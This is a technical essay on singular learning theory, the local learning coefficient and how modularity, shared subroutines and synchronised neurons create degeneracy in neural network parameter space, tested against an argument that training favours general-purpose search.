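# Modularity, shared subroutines and degeneracy in neural network parameter space

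## Degeneracy, the learning coefficient and the question

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, from a handful in a toy network to billions in a large language model. Training starts from random values and changes them little by little to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. We can picture each possible setting of the parameters as a point on the ground and its loss as the height there. This picture is called the loss landscape, and training is a walk downhill on it. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the slope on a small random batch of examples and takes a short step downhill.

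At the bottom of such a landscape, many different parameter settings usually give the same loss, or nearly the same, and a network with this property is called degenerate. Some degeneracy comes from the architecture. A ReLU neuron passes on its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out another example in the attention heads of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, where two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so the two matrices can change without affecting the output. A free direction is a way of changing the parameters that leaves the loss unchanged.

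Free directions that come with the architecture exist more or less everywhere in the landscape, so they give no reason to expect one solution over another. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet calls them "boring". He is interested in how different solutions to the same task can have different kinds and amounts of degeneracy. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe and his students developed over some twenty years, is a theory of Bayesian statistics general enough to cover these differences. Much of classical statistics assumes a regular model, in which different parameters always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions, but neural networks meet neither condition.

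This theory has led to the claim that a trained network made of weakly interacting modules is more degenerate than one whose parts interact strongly. It has also led to the claim that a network that uses one subroutine for several tasks is more degenerate than one with a separate copy for each. Some people draw a bolder conclusion about search and planning from these claims, and testing it requires a quantitative definition of degeneracy.

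### Volume near a minimum

Take a solution θ* at a minimum of the loss L, and a small tolerance ε. V(ε) is the volume of the set of nearby parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum:

V(ε) = volume of { θ near θ* : L(θ) − L(θ*) < ε }

This set is the basin of the solution, and ε is the loss scale. The basin shrinks as ε shrinks, and how fast it shrinks measures the degeneracy.

In a regular model with d parameters the answer is simple. Near its minimum the loss is a bowl, a sum of d squares with various coefficients. Keeping the loss below ε holds each parameter to an interval whose width is proportional to √ε, and multiplying d such widths gives a volume proportional to ε^(d/2). Watanabe found the form that replaces this when the bowl is degenerate, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of one solution.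 For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). Specifying the parameters precisely enough to halve the error therefore takes λ more bits of information, and in this sense λ measures complexity. A lower λ means that the basin shrinks more slowly as ε decreases, so the solution is more degenerate.

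In an example from Murfet, a model has ten parameters, but its loss near the minimum is a sum of only eight squares. The other two parameters are free, so the minima fill a plane, and λ is 8/2 = 4. In general, if N_free of a network's N parameters don't affect the loss and the rest each contribute a square, then λ = (N − N_free)/2. Doubling λ gives the number of parameters that the solution in effect uses, which Bushnaq and colleagues call the effective parameter count. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models, penalizes each model for its number of parameters. Watanabe had already shown that for singular models this penalty should use 2λ instead of N.

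How far 2λ falls below N depends on the solution. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, computes 2λ for certain special points of networks whose neurons apply polynomials. At these points, 2λ equals N minus the dimension of the architecture's own symmetries, so those symmetries account for the entire gap. The claims about modules and shared subroutines require solutions with a larger gap.

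The local learning coefficient (LLC) is λ computed in a ball around one solution, whereas the original coefficient is computed over the whole parameter space. The choice of radius matters. *Almost Bayesian* (2025), a study of SGD dynamics, notes that a region's coefficient is the smallest of the coefficients of its points, so if the ball is wide enough to include a more degenerate point nearby, the LLC takes that point's value.

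Mathematicians have exact values for deep linear networks (networks without any nonlinearity) and some three-layer networks, and only upper bounds for other three-layer networks, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), which adds to the known bounds. For all other networks, the LLC has to be estimated. Lau and colleagues draw random parameter settings, with a pull that keeps them near the trained network, and record how far the loss rises on average. A small rise means a low LLC. Their estimates agreed with the known values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Estimates for ordinary networks can't be checked this way, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing them only between networks in the same setting.

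### Three small cases

If a model has three parameters, each ranging from −1 to 1, and its loss is w₁², then w₂ and w₃ don't affect the loss. The loss is below ε when w₁ lies between −√ε and √ε, so the volume of this region is 2√ε × 2 × 2 = 8√ε. This makes λ = 1/2 and the effective parameter count 1, which is the same as the number of parameters that affect the loss.

Counting effective parameters fails for the loss w₁²w₂². The loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so its minima form two valleys that cross at the origin. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, informally describes effective dimension as the number of parameters minus one for each valley through the point, which gives 2 − 2 = 0 here. The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) also gives zero, since all its entries are zero at the origin. But a model with no effective parameters would have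 a flat loss, and here moving both parameters away from zero raises the loss.

The volume settles the matter. On the same square, the region where |w₁w₂| < √ε has area

V(ε) = 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

so λ = 1/2, m = 2 and the effective parameter count is 1. The crossing leaves a trace only in the logarithm. At any point along an arm, away from the centre, λ is also 1/2, but with m = 1. So a crossing of free directions does not by itself lower the exponent. A flatter valley can: for w₁²w₂⁴, an example in Lau and colleagues, λ is 1/4. (For a product of even powers, λ is one divided by the highest power.) The logarithm is also slow to fade. The slope of log V against log ε, which should approach 1/2, is still 0.35 at ε = 0.01 and 0.44 at ε = 10⁻⁶.

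In the remaining case λ depends on how closely one looks. Bushnaq and colleagues take a single parameter with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Far from zero the fourth power dominates and near zero the square does, and the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. For ε well above c⁴ the condition is roughly w⁴ < ε, so

V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4), with exponent 1/4.

For ε well below c⁴ it is roughly c²w² < ε, so

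V(ε) ≈ 2√ε / c, with exponent 1/2.

The paper gives the crossover as c^(1/4) and puts c² in the denominator of the second volume. Both are slips that don't affect the two exponents. With c = 0.1, the crossover is around ε = 0.0001. The effective parameter count is 0.52 at ε = 0.01, exactly 2/3 at ε = 0.0002 and 0.99 at ε = 10⁻⁶.

So w counts as one full parameter in the limit as ε goes to 0, however small c is. If c were a billionth, no practical measurement could distinguish the loss from w⁴, but the strict definition would still give 1/2.

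### Behavioural loss and a finite loss scale

Real networks seldom have directions that are exactly free, and plenty that are almost free. For them Bushnaq and colleagues stop short of the limit and take the exponent at a chosen loss scale, the local slope of log V against log ε:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

They view a trained network as an algorithm plus some noise that further training would have removed. They cite a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic), whose loss improves when certain parts are deleted. Two networks that differ only in this noise should count as the same, and they do when ε is set to about the size of the noise.

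They also replace the loss itself. The training loss has two defects for this purpose. Two image classifiers may each get five per cent of the pictures wrong, but different pictures: their losses are equal and their functions are not, and a measure of how freely one can rewrite a given network should not run them together. Besides, the LLC is defined only at a minimum, and researchers usually stop training before reaching one. The behavioural loss avoids both problems by comparing a network with itself. It is the average, over the training inputs, of the squared distance between the outputs at the new parameters θ and the outputs at the original θ*:

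L_B(θ) = average over x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²

The behavioural loss is zero at θ* by construction, so θ* is always a minimum. Any parameter setting with zero behavioural loss matches the original network's outputs on every training input, though it may differ on other inputs. Because matching outputs is a stricter condition than matching average loss, the behavioural LLC is at least as high as the ordinary one.

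The effective parameter count in the full sense is twice λ(ε) for the behavioural loss. It has a definite value only for a fixed ε, and how to choose ε is an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing it according to the question being studied. For instance, a researcher who trains several networks on one task from different random starts could set ε near the variance between them. In the case of c²w² + w⁴, the same solution can have an effective parameter count of one half or one, depending on ε.

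### Two senses of "larger basin"

People often describe a solution with a low learning coefficient as having a large basin. "Large basin" can mean either that the exponent λ is lower or that V(ε) is larger at some given ε. V(ε) also depends on the constant c.

A more degenerate solution can have a smaller basin. Let two parameters range from −1 to 1. Solution A has loss 1,000,000 w₁², a very steep valley with one free direction, so λ = 1/2 and V(ε) = 0.004√ε. Solution B has loss w₁² + w₂², a gentle bowl with no free direction, so λ = 1 and V(ε) = πε. A is more degenerate, but at ε = 0.01 B's basin is nearly eighty times larger. A's basin is larger only when ε is below about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

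As ε approaches zero, the exponent always outweighs the constant, because its contribution to log V grows without bound while the constant's stays fixed. But the constant can be very large in large networks. At ε = 10⁻⁶, having one fewer effective parameter increases a solution's volume by a factor of 1,000, while being one per cent wider in each of 1,000 other directions increases another solution's volume by a factor of about 21,000.

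Scherlis and Belrose (2025), of the AI research group EleutherAI, measure the volume itself for this reason in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They estimate how likely it is that parameters drawn from the distribution used to initialise training would behave like a given trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance that the two networks' predicted probabilities differ by less than 0.01 nats, a unit of information, at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. This figure is rough because their method tends to underestimate the volume. Still, when volumes are this small, the constant alone could easily make the volumes of two solutions differ by thousands of orders of magnitude.

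Lau and colleagues prove that the exponent λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, which gives it a clear advantage over V(ε). Because V(ε) can change, a statement about volume depends on how parameter space is measured. Scherlis and Belrose take their measure from the network's initialisation.

### The inference under test

A general-purpose search is a process that takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that scores well on it. A goal slot is a place inside a network that holds a goal, which can change while the search machinery stays the same. A route planner that accepts any destination is a narrow example of both. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, johnswentworth (2022) gives reasons to expect such a process in trained systems. The alternative is task-specific circuitry, in which separate mechanisms each handle one task or kind of input without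 a shared search.

The argument from degeneracy to search has four steps:

1. Structure lowers λ. Weakly coupled modules and shared subroutines both leave a network with more free directions than an unstructured network of equal loss.
2. At equal loss, a lower λ means more posterior weight, the share of belief that Bayesian learning gives to a region of parameter space after seeing the data.
3. Reuse, one set of weights doing the same computation for several tasks, lowers λ more than any other kind of structure.
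4. General-purpose search is maximal reuse, because one planner serves every task and only the contents of the goal slot change.

If all four hold, training should favour a search with a goal slot over a collection of task-specific circuits.

The best-supported step is that a lower λ gives a region more posterior weight. After n data points, Bayesian learning has multiplied the weight of each parameter setting by about e^(−n × excess loss), so most of the remaining weight is on settings with an excess loss below roughly 1/n. The weight of a region is then close to V(1/n), which scales as n^(−λ). The free energy is the negative logarithm of this weight once the loss at the minimum is included. With a million data points and equal losses, having one fewer effective parameter multiplies the weight by a thousand, constants aside. But the theorem covers only Bayesian learning. Lau and colleagues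 write that they only "suspect" the same bias in SGD, and Murfet says that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to SGD.

The steps about structure and reuse cannot rely on the everyday idea that a neater algorithm is simpler. Lau and colleagues build a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. Near w = 1, where the model computes the simple function, λ is 1/2. Near w = 0, where it computes the lookup table, λ is 1/16, so Bayesian learning favours the table. They admit that the model is contrived, since the parameters of a real network work more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made programs. Even so, the example shows that a defender of the argument has to establish that a planner with a goal slot takes fewer effective parameters than the separate circuits it would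 replace, in the architecture that has to implement both.

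## How structure inside a network creates free directions

To compare the effective parameter count of a planner with that of the circuits it would replace, we need to know which weight changes leave the outputs unchanged. A large network has far too many weights to test every combination. We can instead find all the candidate changes at once from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which has a simple form for squared error.

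### The Hessian at a minimum

Write y_k(x) for the k-th output on input x. Differentiating the behavioural loss twice gives two terms. One has as a factor the gap between the outputs at θ and those at θ*, so it vanishes at θ*. The other remains:

H_ab = 2 · average over x of Σ_k (∂y_k/∂θ_a)(∂y_k/∂θ_b)

Each entry multiplies the effect of one parameter on an output by the effect of another and adds up the products over all outputs and training inputs. Mathematicians call a table of inner products like this a Gram matrix. It makes the curvature along any direction v in parameter space easy to read:

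vᵀHv = 2 · average over x of Σ_k (rate at which y_k changes along v)²

A sum of squares is zero only when every term is zero, so a direction has zero curvature exactly when moving along it changes no output on any training input, to first order. Other common losses weight some outputs more than others, but Bushnaq and colleagues expect the result to be largely the same.

### Two forum posts and an objection

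This way of looking for free directions comes from two 2022 forum posts. Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, considers a network with N parameters, one output and k training inputs, where N is larger than k. Holding the output constant on each input removes at most one dimension from parameter space, so at least N − k dimensions normally remain. More can remain only if the gradients for different inputs are linearly dependent, meaning that some are weighted sums of the others.

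Hebbar attributes such dependence to the network discarding information. If several inputs produce identical activations in some layer, all later layers treat them alike, so their gradients with respect to the later weights are identical. The gradients can differ only in the weights before that layer. When m inputs produce the same activations in a layer and fewer than m − 1 parameters come before it, the m gradients must be dependent.

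*Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022) interprets the same matrix as a table of overlaps between features. Its example is the model θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, whose gradient with respect to the parameters is (1, x, cos x). Each entry of the Hessian is therefore the inner product of two of these functions over the training inputs. If the three functions are linearly dependent on those inputs, there is a free direction. For example, suppose the only training inputs are 0 and π. Then cos x equals 1 − 2x/π at both, so adding t to θ₀ and subtracting 2t/π from θ₁ and t from θ₂ changes neither output. Features that are small or nearly dependent give small eigenvalues, which also widen the basin.

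One of Spencer Becker-Kahn's objections in the comments was that the formula depends on squared error, which Hebbar had not made explicit. Hebbar replied that at a minimum with a perfect fit, the Hessian and the matrix of gradients also have the same rank for other common losses, given a suitable choice of what counts as the output. At an imperfect minimum, the term containing the gap can be nonzero. The behavioural loss avoids this problem because its minimum at θ* is always a perfect fit.

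Becker-Kahn also found the explanation in terms of information loss close to circular, because saying that a network cannot distinguish some inputs is nearly the same as saying that its gradients are dependent, so the first hardly explains the second. The calculations are standard facts about smooth functions, and Becker-Kahn doubted that they could lead to a discovery specific to deep learning. Hebbar answered that they were only groundwork for the claim about information loss, but later conceded that the post had not held up well and that its exact claim probably didn't apply to practical networks. Becker-Kahn also asked what "feature" meant in the second post, where the gradient in the example consists of recognisable functions of x only because the model is linear in its parameters. Bushnaq replied that a feature is any function from the input to the activation of a neuron or a combination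 of neurons, and that the calculation was a hint and not a derivation.

The early experiments were not encouraging either. In networks with about 20 parameters and four data points, Hebbar found that the number of free dimensions was a poor predictor of which solution training would reach. *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, another 2022 post, reported experiments on XOR, which also has four data points. Across 150 training runs for each network, the most common number of near-zero eigenvalues was a little below the maximum, and the flattest minima became rarer as the networks grew wider. This may be because slightly less flat basins are more numerous. One commenter added that a basin with a flat floor can still be hard to reach if its walls are steep.

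### Dependent activations

Becker-Kahn's complaint that any smooth function would do loses some of its force once the layers of a network enter the calculation. A neuron i receives the weighted sum p_i = Σ_j W_ij a_j, its preactivation, where a_j is the activation of neuron j in the layer before. Changing W_ij shifts p_i in proportion to a_j, and the outputs respond to p_i at a rate given by the Jacobian ∂y_k/∂p_i. By the chain rule,

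∂y_k/∂W_ij = (∂y_k/∂p_i) · a_j

Every weight gradient is a Jacobian times an activation. If the Jacobians or the activations are linearly dependent over the training data, the gradients are too, and the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. Bushnaq and colleagues count these zero eigenvalues.

Suppose the activations of a layer satisfy Σ_j c_j a_j(x) = 0 on every training input. Adding any multiple of the numbers c_j to the incoming weights of a neuron in the next layer then leaves its preactivation unchanged. Each neuron in the next layer contributes one such direction, so a single relation gives as many free directions as that layer has neurons.

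Suppose a layer of width 10 feeds a layer of width 20 through 200 weights, ignoring biases. If the activations of the first layer span only 7 dimensions, they satisfy 3 independent linear relations, which give 3 × 20 = 60 free directions and leave at most 140 effective parameters. The second layer's preactivations stay the same however far the weights move along any combination of these directions.

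In practice the relations are only approximate. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes of a layer's activation space to line up with the directions of greatest variation. Let s be the typical size of the activations along one of these axes. Changing a weight on that axis by δ raises the loss by roughly s²δ², so the loss stays below ε as long as δ is below about √ε/s. At ε = 0.0001, the weights on an axis with s below 0.01 can change by 1 or more, so they don't count toward the effective number of parameters at that loss scale.

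### Dependent Jacobians

The Jacobians can be dependent in the same way. Suppose there are numbers c_i for which Σ_i c_i ∂y_k/∂p_i = 0 for every output and every training input. Shifting the preactivations in the proportions c_i then has no first-order effect on the outputs. Changing the weights from any one neuron in the previous layer can produce such a shift, so each relation gives as many zero eigenvalues as that layer has neurons. In the example, one relation would give 10, but 3 of these are among the 60 already counted, so the total would be 67.

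Bushnaq and colleagues warn that these directions may not be free. Suppose that a preactivation p is zero on all the training data and affects the output only through p². The derivative of p² at zero is zero, so the Jacobian is zero too. If p receives an input x through a weight w that starts at zero, raising w changes the output by w²x² and the loss by an amount proportional to w⁴. The loss therefore rises even though the Hessian's eigenvalue in this direction is zero. The weight contributes 1/4 to the learning coefficient λ, while an ordinary parameter contributes 1/2, so w counts as half a parameter.

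The rank of the Hessian is only a lower bound on the effective parameter count. A reply to the post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives the losses w⁴, w⁶ and w⁸ as examples, which differ in λ but all have a second derivative of zero at the minimum.

Bushnaq and colleagues also claim that a dependence among the Jacobians of a later layer necessarily implies one in earlier layers. This is true of linear layers of equal width, but it can fail with ReLUs. Suppose an output is the sum of two ReLU neurons' activations. One of the two activation dimensions is then redundant, because the output depends only on their sum. But if the neurons switch on for different inputs, the output depends on each preactivation separately, so neither preactivation is redundant.

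### Synchronised neurons

Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU neurons synchronised if they switch on for exactly the same training inputs. A block of synchronised neurons acts as a linear map when it is on and contributes nothing when it is off. Its incoming and outgoing weights therefore affect the outputs only through their product, so multiplying the incoming weights by an invertible matrix C and the outgoing weights by its inverse leaves the outputs unchanged. The entries of C must not be negative, or the mixing could flip the sign of a neuron's pre-activation and change when it switches on.

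For a block of S neurons, C has S² entries, which gives S² free directions. S of these are the rescalings that every ReLU network has, so a synchronised pair adds two free directions and a block of five adds 20. If a whole layer is synchronised, the weight matrices on either side of it act as a single matrix. Passing variables through a layer without computing anything new adds no effective parameters. Attention heads behave similarly. If two heads in a layer attend to the same positions on all the training data, the number of free directions they add is twice the square of the head size, or 8,192 for heads of size 64.

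It is easy to count the same free direction twice. Let a single input x feed two ReLU neurons through positive weights w₁ and w₂, and let the output be their sum with weights v₁ and v₂. Both neurons switch on when x is positive, so the S² rule gives four free directions. But the network has only four parameters, and its output on positive inputs is (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)x. Preserving v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ leaves three free directions. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for the overlap by squaring the number of dimensions that the block's preactivations span, instead of the number of neurons. That number is 1 here, which gives one free direction. Dependent activations and dependent Jacobians add one each, for a total of three.

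### Other sources, and the limits of the count

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that these three sources are not a complete list. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) look for changes other than reordering and rescaling neurons that preserve a network's function on every input. They prove that if a hidden layer's activations always stay within a lower-dimensional subspace, different weights in the next layer can give the same function. This is the rigorous counterpart of the count for dependent activations. They also describe other mechanisms. Small changes to the incoming weights of a neuron that never switches on have no effect, and if two neurons in adjacent layers are never on together, the weight between them generally doesn't matter.

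Extra degeneracy is not inevitable. Grigsby and colleagues prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, a non-zero share of parameter space has no hidden symmetries. Their experiments with randomly initialised networks suggest that parameter settings without hidden symmetries become rarer with depth and more common as the width and the input dimension grow together. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of parameter settings that compute the same function but have different numbers of free directions, because they differ in how many independent ways a small parameter change can alter the function. A planner's effective parameter count can therefore depend on how the network implements it, as well as on what it computes.

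Bushnaq and colleagues count free directions using only the training inputs. In the model θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂cos x, the change that preserved the outputs at 0 and π alters the output at 2π by 4t. This direction is free because there are so few training inputs, so it gives no information about how the model computes. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, tends to push weights that don't affect the training outputs to zero, which limits the errors they can cause on new inputs.

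ReLUs add another difficulty because the slope of the loss can jump where a neuron switches on or off. According to *Curvature in the Looking-Glass* (2024), the Hessian does not always approximate the curvature well near such jumps. Two neurons may be synchronised on the training set but stop being synchronised after a modest change to the weights.

### From free directions to absent interactions

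Free directions let us rewrite a network without changing its outputs on the training data, and Bushnaq and colleagues use this to remove connections. In the layer of width 10 whose activations span 7 dimensions, we can choose seven neurons that span the space and express the other three as combinations of them. Transferring the outgoing weights of those three to the seven, in the right proportions, leaves the sums received by all 20 neurons in the next layer unchanged. The three neurons' 60 outgoing weights are then zero, which removes one connection for each free direction.

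For synchronised neurons, they change the variables instead. The neurons in a block all turn on and off together, so mixing their values before the ReLU gives the same result as mixing them after it. With the right mixture, a square part of the incoming weight matrix becomes the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a block of five neurons with independent preactivations, this creates 20 zeros, one for each free direction beyond the rescalings. The new variables are combinations of neurons and need not behave like ReLU neurons.

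The second step preserves the zeros from the first, and both steps can be repeated for each layer from input to output. This proves that the network has a representation with at least as many non-interacting pairs of variables in adjacent layers as effective parameters lost to dependent activations or synchronised neurons, not counting the ordinary rescalings. Having few interacting pairs is called interaction sparsity. The result does not cover parameters lost to dependent Jacobians.

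The construction relies on exact relations, so it is hard to apply to real networks. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried a more practical method in *The Local Interaction Basis*. They dropped directions in which activations hardly varied or hardly affected the next layer, and rotated the rest to reduce interactions. Then they deleted the weakest interactions as long as the network kept its performance. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, needed fewer interactions in this representation than after PCA alone. In two small language models, GPT2-small and Tinystories-1M, the interactions stayed fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and it may fail on language models because they have more.

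Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that degeneracy implies sparsity, and the converse is false. For example, a linear layer that maps ten inputs to ten outputs through the identity matrix has 100 weights, 90 of which are zero, which is about as sparse as a working layer can be. But if the inputs span all ten dimensions, changing any weight, including a zero weight, changes an output, and the loss rises in all 100 directions. The effective parameter count is therefore 100, the same as for a dense matrix with the same inputs. Because the zero weights have to stay at zero, they still count as parameters, so the claim that weakly coupled modules lower λ needs a separate argument.

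## Weakly coupled modules

Bushnaq and colleagues expect modular networks to have a low learning coefficient because separate modules can keep weights free that coupling might constrain. Suppose a network does two tasks, and each task leaves some of its weights free to change. If separate parts of the network do the two tasks, we can change the free weights in both parts at once. But if one part uses the internal variables of the other, a change that is harmless in the second part may disturb the first. This argument doesn't rely on sparse wiring, which can't by itself make a network more degenerate because a weight that has to stay at zero still counts as a parameter.

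They call this argument heuristic and claim only that, all else equal, a more modular network tends to have fewer effective parameters. A particular non-modular network may still have fewer than a particular modular one. They add that the tendency could fail in practice if modularity raises the effective parameter count for some unrelated reason, or if real tasks have no modular solution with a low loss.

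### Free directions that interfere

The number of degrees of freedom is the number of parameters minus the effective parameter count. In the earlier example with loss w₁² and two unused parameters, the two free directions don't interfere with each other, so they give two degrees of freedom.

With the loss w₁²w₂², moving either parameter away from the origin stops the other from being free, so the two free directions give only one degree of freedom. Interference can also be partial, as with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which leaves one and a half degrees of freedom.

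### Two separate modules

Let module M₁ turn an input x₁ into some of the outputs, and let M₂ turn x₂ into the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues sort the weights into three groups: θ₁ inside M₁, θ₂ inside M₂, and θ₁₂ for the connections between the modules. For now, θ₁₂ is zero and stays there. The behavioural loss adds up squared errors over the outputs, so it splits into two parts with no parameter in common:

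L_B = L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂)

The paper reports that the degrees of freedom of the modules then add up, but it leaves out the calculation, which is short. If L₁ and L₂ are each below ε/2, their sum is below ε. If their sum is below ε, each of them is below ε. The volumes therefore satisfy

V₁(ε/2) · V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε) · V₂(ε)

Halving ε changes only the constant in front of each power law, so both bounds have the exponent λ₁ + λ₂, and the learning coefficient of the pair is

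λ = λ₁ + λ₂

For example, if M₁ has 10 weights and 6 effective parameters, and M₂ has 20 weights and 11 effective parameters, the pair has 17 effective parameters and 13 degrees of freedom, which include all 4 from M₁ and all 9 from M₂.

### Modules joined through a few variables

Suppose M₂ reads some internal variables v₁, …, v_m of M₁. Bushnaq and colleagues represent M₁ as a graph whose nodes are activations, connected to the rest of the network through its inputs, its outputs and these mediating variables. A free direction inside M₁ is guaranteed not to interfere with M₂ only if moving along it leaves every mediating variable unchanged.

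To count such directions they use a constrained loss, which adds a penalty for changing the mediating variables:

L₁,C(θ₁) = L₁(θ₁) + average over x of Σ_i (v_i(θ₁, x) − v_i(θ₁*, x))²

The penalty can only shrink the region of low loss, so the constrained coefficient λ₁,C is at least as high as λ₁. Suppose M₁ computes ax₁ and bx₁ in two hidden neurons and outputs their sum. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged, so the two weights make one effective parameter. If M₂ takes ax₁ as input, then a has to stay fixed, and therefore so does b, which makes two effective parameters.

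With θ₁₂ held at its trained values, the paper gives the effective parameter count of the whole network as 2(λ₁,C + λ₂). (If M₁ also reads variables from M₂, then M₂ needs a constrained loss too.) This count is an upper bound, because M₂'s weights can sometimes compensate for a change in the variables it reads, and the constrained loss doesn't account for that. For example, suppose M₁ computes v = wx₁ and outputs uv, M₂ outputs g(v + dx₂), and all four weights equal 1. Doubling w and d while halving u and g changes neither output, so there are only three effective parameters, but the formula gives four, two for each module.

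### Links of varying strength

So far a variable has either been a mediating variable or not, whereas real connections vary in strength. Let a mediating variable v reach M₂ through a single weight w. Changing v by Δv shifts the outputs in proportion to wΔv and so raises the loss by about w²(Δv)². To keep this below ε we need

(Δv)² < ε/w²

A weak link thus imposes the same constraint as a strong one, but with a looser tolerance.

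Suppose a link of weight 1 removes γ̃ degrees of freedom. Each effective parameter adds 1/2 to the exponent of the volume, so this link multiplies the volume of the basin by ε^(γ̃/2). A link of weight w has the tolerance ε/w² instead of ε, so it multiplies the volume by (ε/w²)^(γ̃/2). If we write this factor as ε^(γ/2) and take logarithms, we get

γ log ε = γ̃ (log ε − 2 log w)

γ = (1 − 2 log w / log ε) γ̃

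The formula applies when w lies between √ε and 1. When w is below √ε, the link is too weak to matter at that loss scale, and γ is zero.

With ε = 0.0001, a link of 1 incurs the full penalty γ̃, a link of 0.1 incurs half of it, and a link of 0.01 incurs none. Two links of 0.1 therefore incur the same penalty as one link of 1, although their weights add up to only 0.2. One link of 0.2 would incur about 0.65 γ̃, so sending the same total strength through one variable incurs a smaller penalty than spreading it over two.

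In general, we combine links by dividing each weight by √ε and adding the logarithms of the results. Bushnaq and colleagues propose looking for modules by dividing a network so that this sum, taken over the links between the parts, is as small as possible. The rule assumes that every link would remove the same amount of degeneracy at full strength and that the constraints are independent. They expect full independence to be rare and offer the rule as a rough starting guess.

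The logarithmic rule doesn't give the effective parameter count, which the paper defines as twice the slope of log V against log ε. Suppose v is a parameter between −1 and 1, with loss w²v². At ε = 0.0001, a link of weight 1 confines v to a hundredth of its range, and a link of weight 0.1 confines it to a tenth. The weaker link therefore reduces log V by half as much, as the rule predicts. But both widths shrink in proportion to √ε, so the slope is 1/2 in both cases and v counts as one full parameter. For a link of weight w, the slope is zero when ε is above w² and 1/2 when it is below.

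The formula for γ gives twice the average slope between ε = 1 and the chosen ε, rather than λ(ε). It is still useful for Bayesian learning, where the weight of a region after n data points is close to V(1/n) and so depends on the total volume lost.

### The weights between modules

All these counts hold θ₁₂ fixed. If the connecting weights can vary, they may add free directions, which may interfere with those inside the modules, and they also add constraints. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their argument doesn't determine how much varying these weights adds to the effective parameter count, so they can't confidently conclude that networks with more separate modules have lower counts overall.

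This omission can cancel the whole advantage. Take the linear model y = Wx, where W is a 2 × 2 matrix and the two inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance. The behavioural loss is the sum of the squared changes in the four entries of W. Its basin is a four-dimensional ball with a volume proportional to ε², so λ = 2 for any W. (Correlated inputs stretch the ball, but as long as they span both dimensions the exponent is the same.)

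If the true W is diagonal, the model consists of two separate modules with one weight each. With the off-diagonal weights fixed at zero, each module has a coefficient of 1/2, and the model has two effective parameters. With all the weights free to vary, it has four, the same as for a dense matrix, because changing an off-diagonal zero changes an output, so those entries are as constrained as any others.

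Deleting the two cross-connections from the architecture gives a model with two effective parameters, but training them to zero does not. This fits the view of Lau and colleagues that the LLC measures how complex a solution is for a particular model, and that another model may have a different LLC for the same task.

### Deep linear networks

A single matrix is a very limited test, because it has no hidden layer in which to form modules. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the exact coefficient for linear networks of any depth. Let r be the rank of the matrix that the whole network computes. If at least one layer has width r, then without biases

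λ = r (inputs + outputs − r) / 2

When every layer is wider than r, the formula has another term that depends on how much wider the layers are. Biases add half the number of outputs to the coefficient. The formula doesn't depend on whether the matrix is block-diagonal, so two maps of equal rank have equal coefficients regardless of how modular they are.

A network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs has 32 weights. If it computes a matrix of rank 4, λ is 8 and the effective parameter count is 16. If this matrix consists of two separate 2 × 2 blocks and each block uses its own two hidden neurons, then each block is a small network with widths 2, 2 and 2, λ = 2 and four effective parameters. By additivity, the two blocks together have eight effective parameters. The 16 weights connecting the blocks contribute the other eight, so the total is 16, the same as for a dense matrix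 of rank 4.

Rank does affect λ. For a rank-2 matrix in the same network, λ drops to 7.5 and the effective count to 15, whether the network passes on two inputs and ignores the other two or mixes all four into two combinations.

The diagonal and dense matrices here compute different functions, but the argument from degeneracy to search needs a comparison between solutions with equal loss. A linear network that copies its four inputs to its four outputs provides one. In one solution, both layers are the identity matrix, which makes four separate channels. In another, the first layer is an invertible matrix C that mixes all the inputs in the hidden neurons, and the second layer is C⁻¹, which separates them again. Multiplying the first layer by C and the second by C⁻¹ is a smooth, reversible change of parameters that leaves the loss unchanged. Lau and colleagues prove that such a change preserves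 the LLC, so the modular and mixed solutions have the same LLC.

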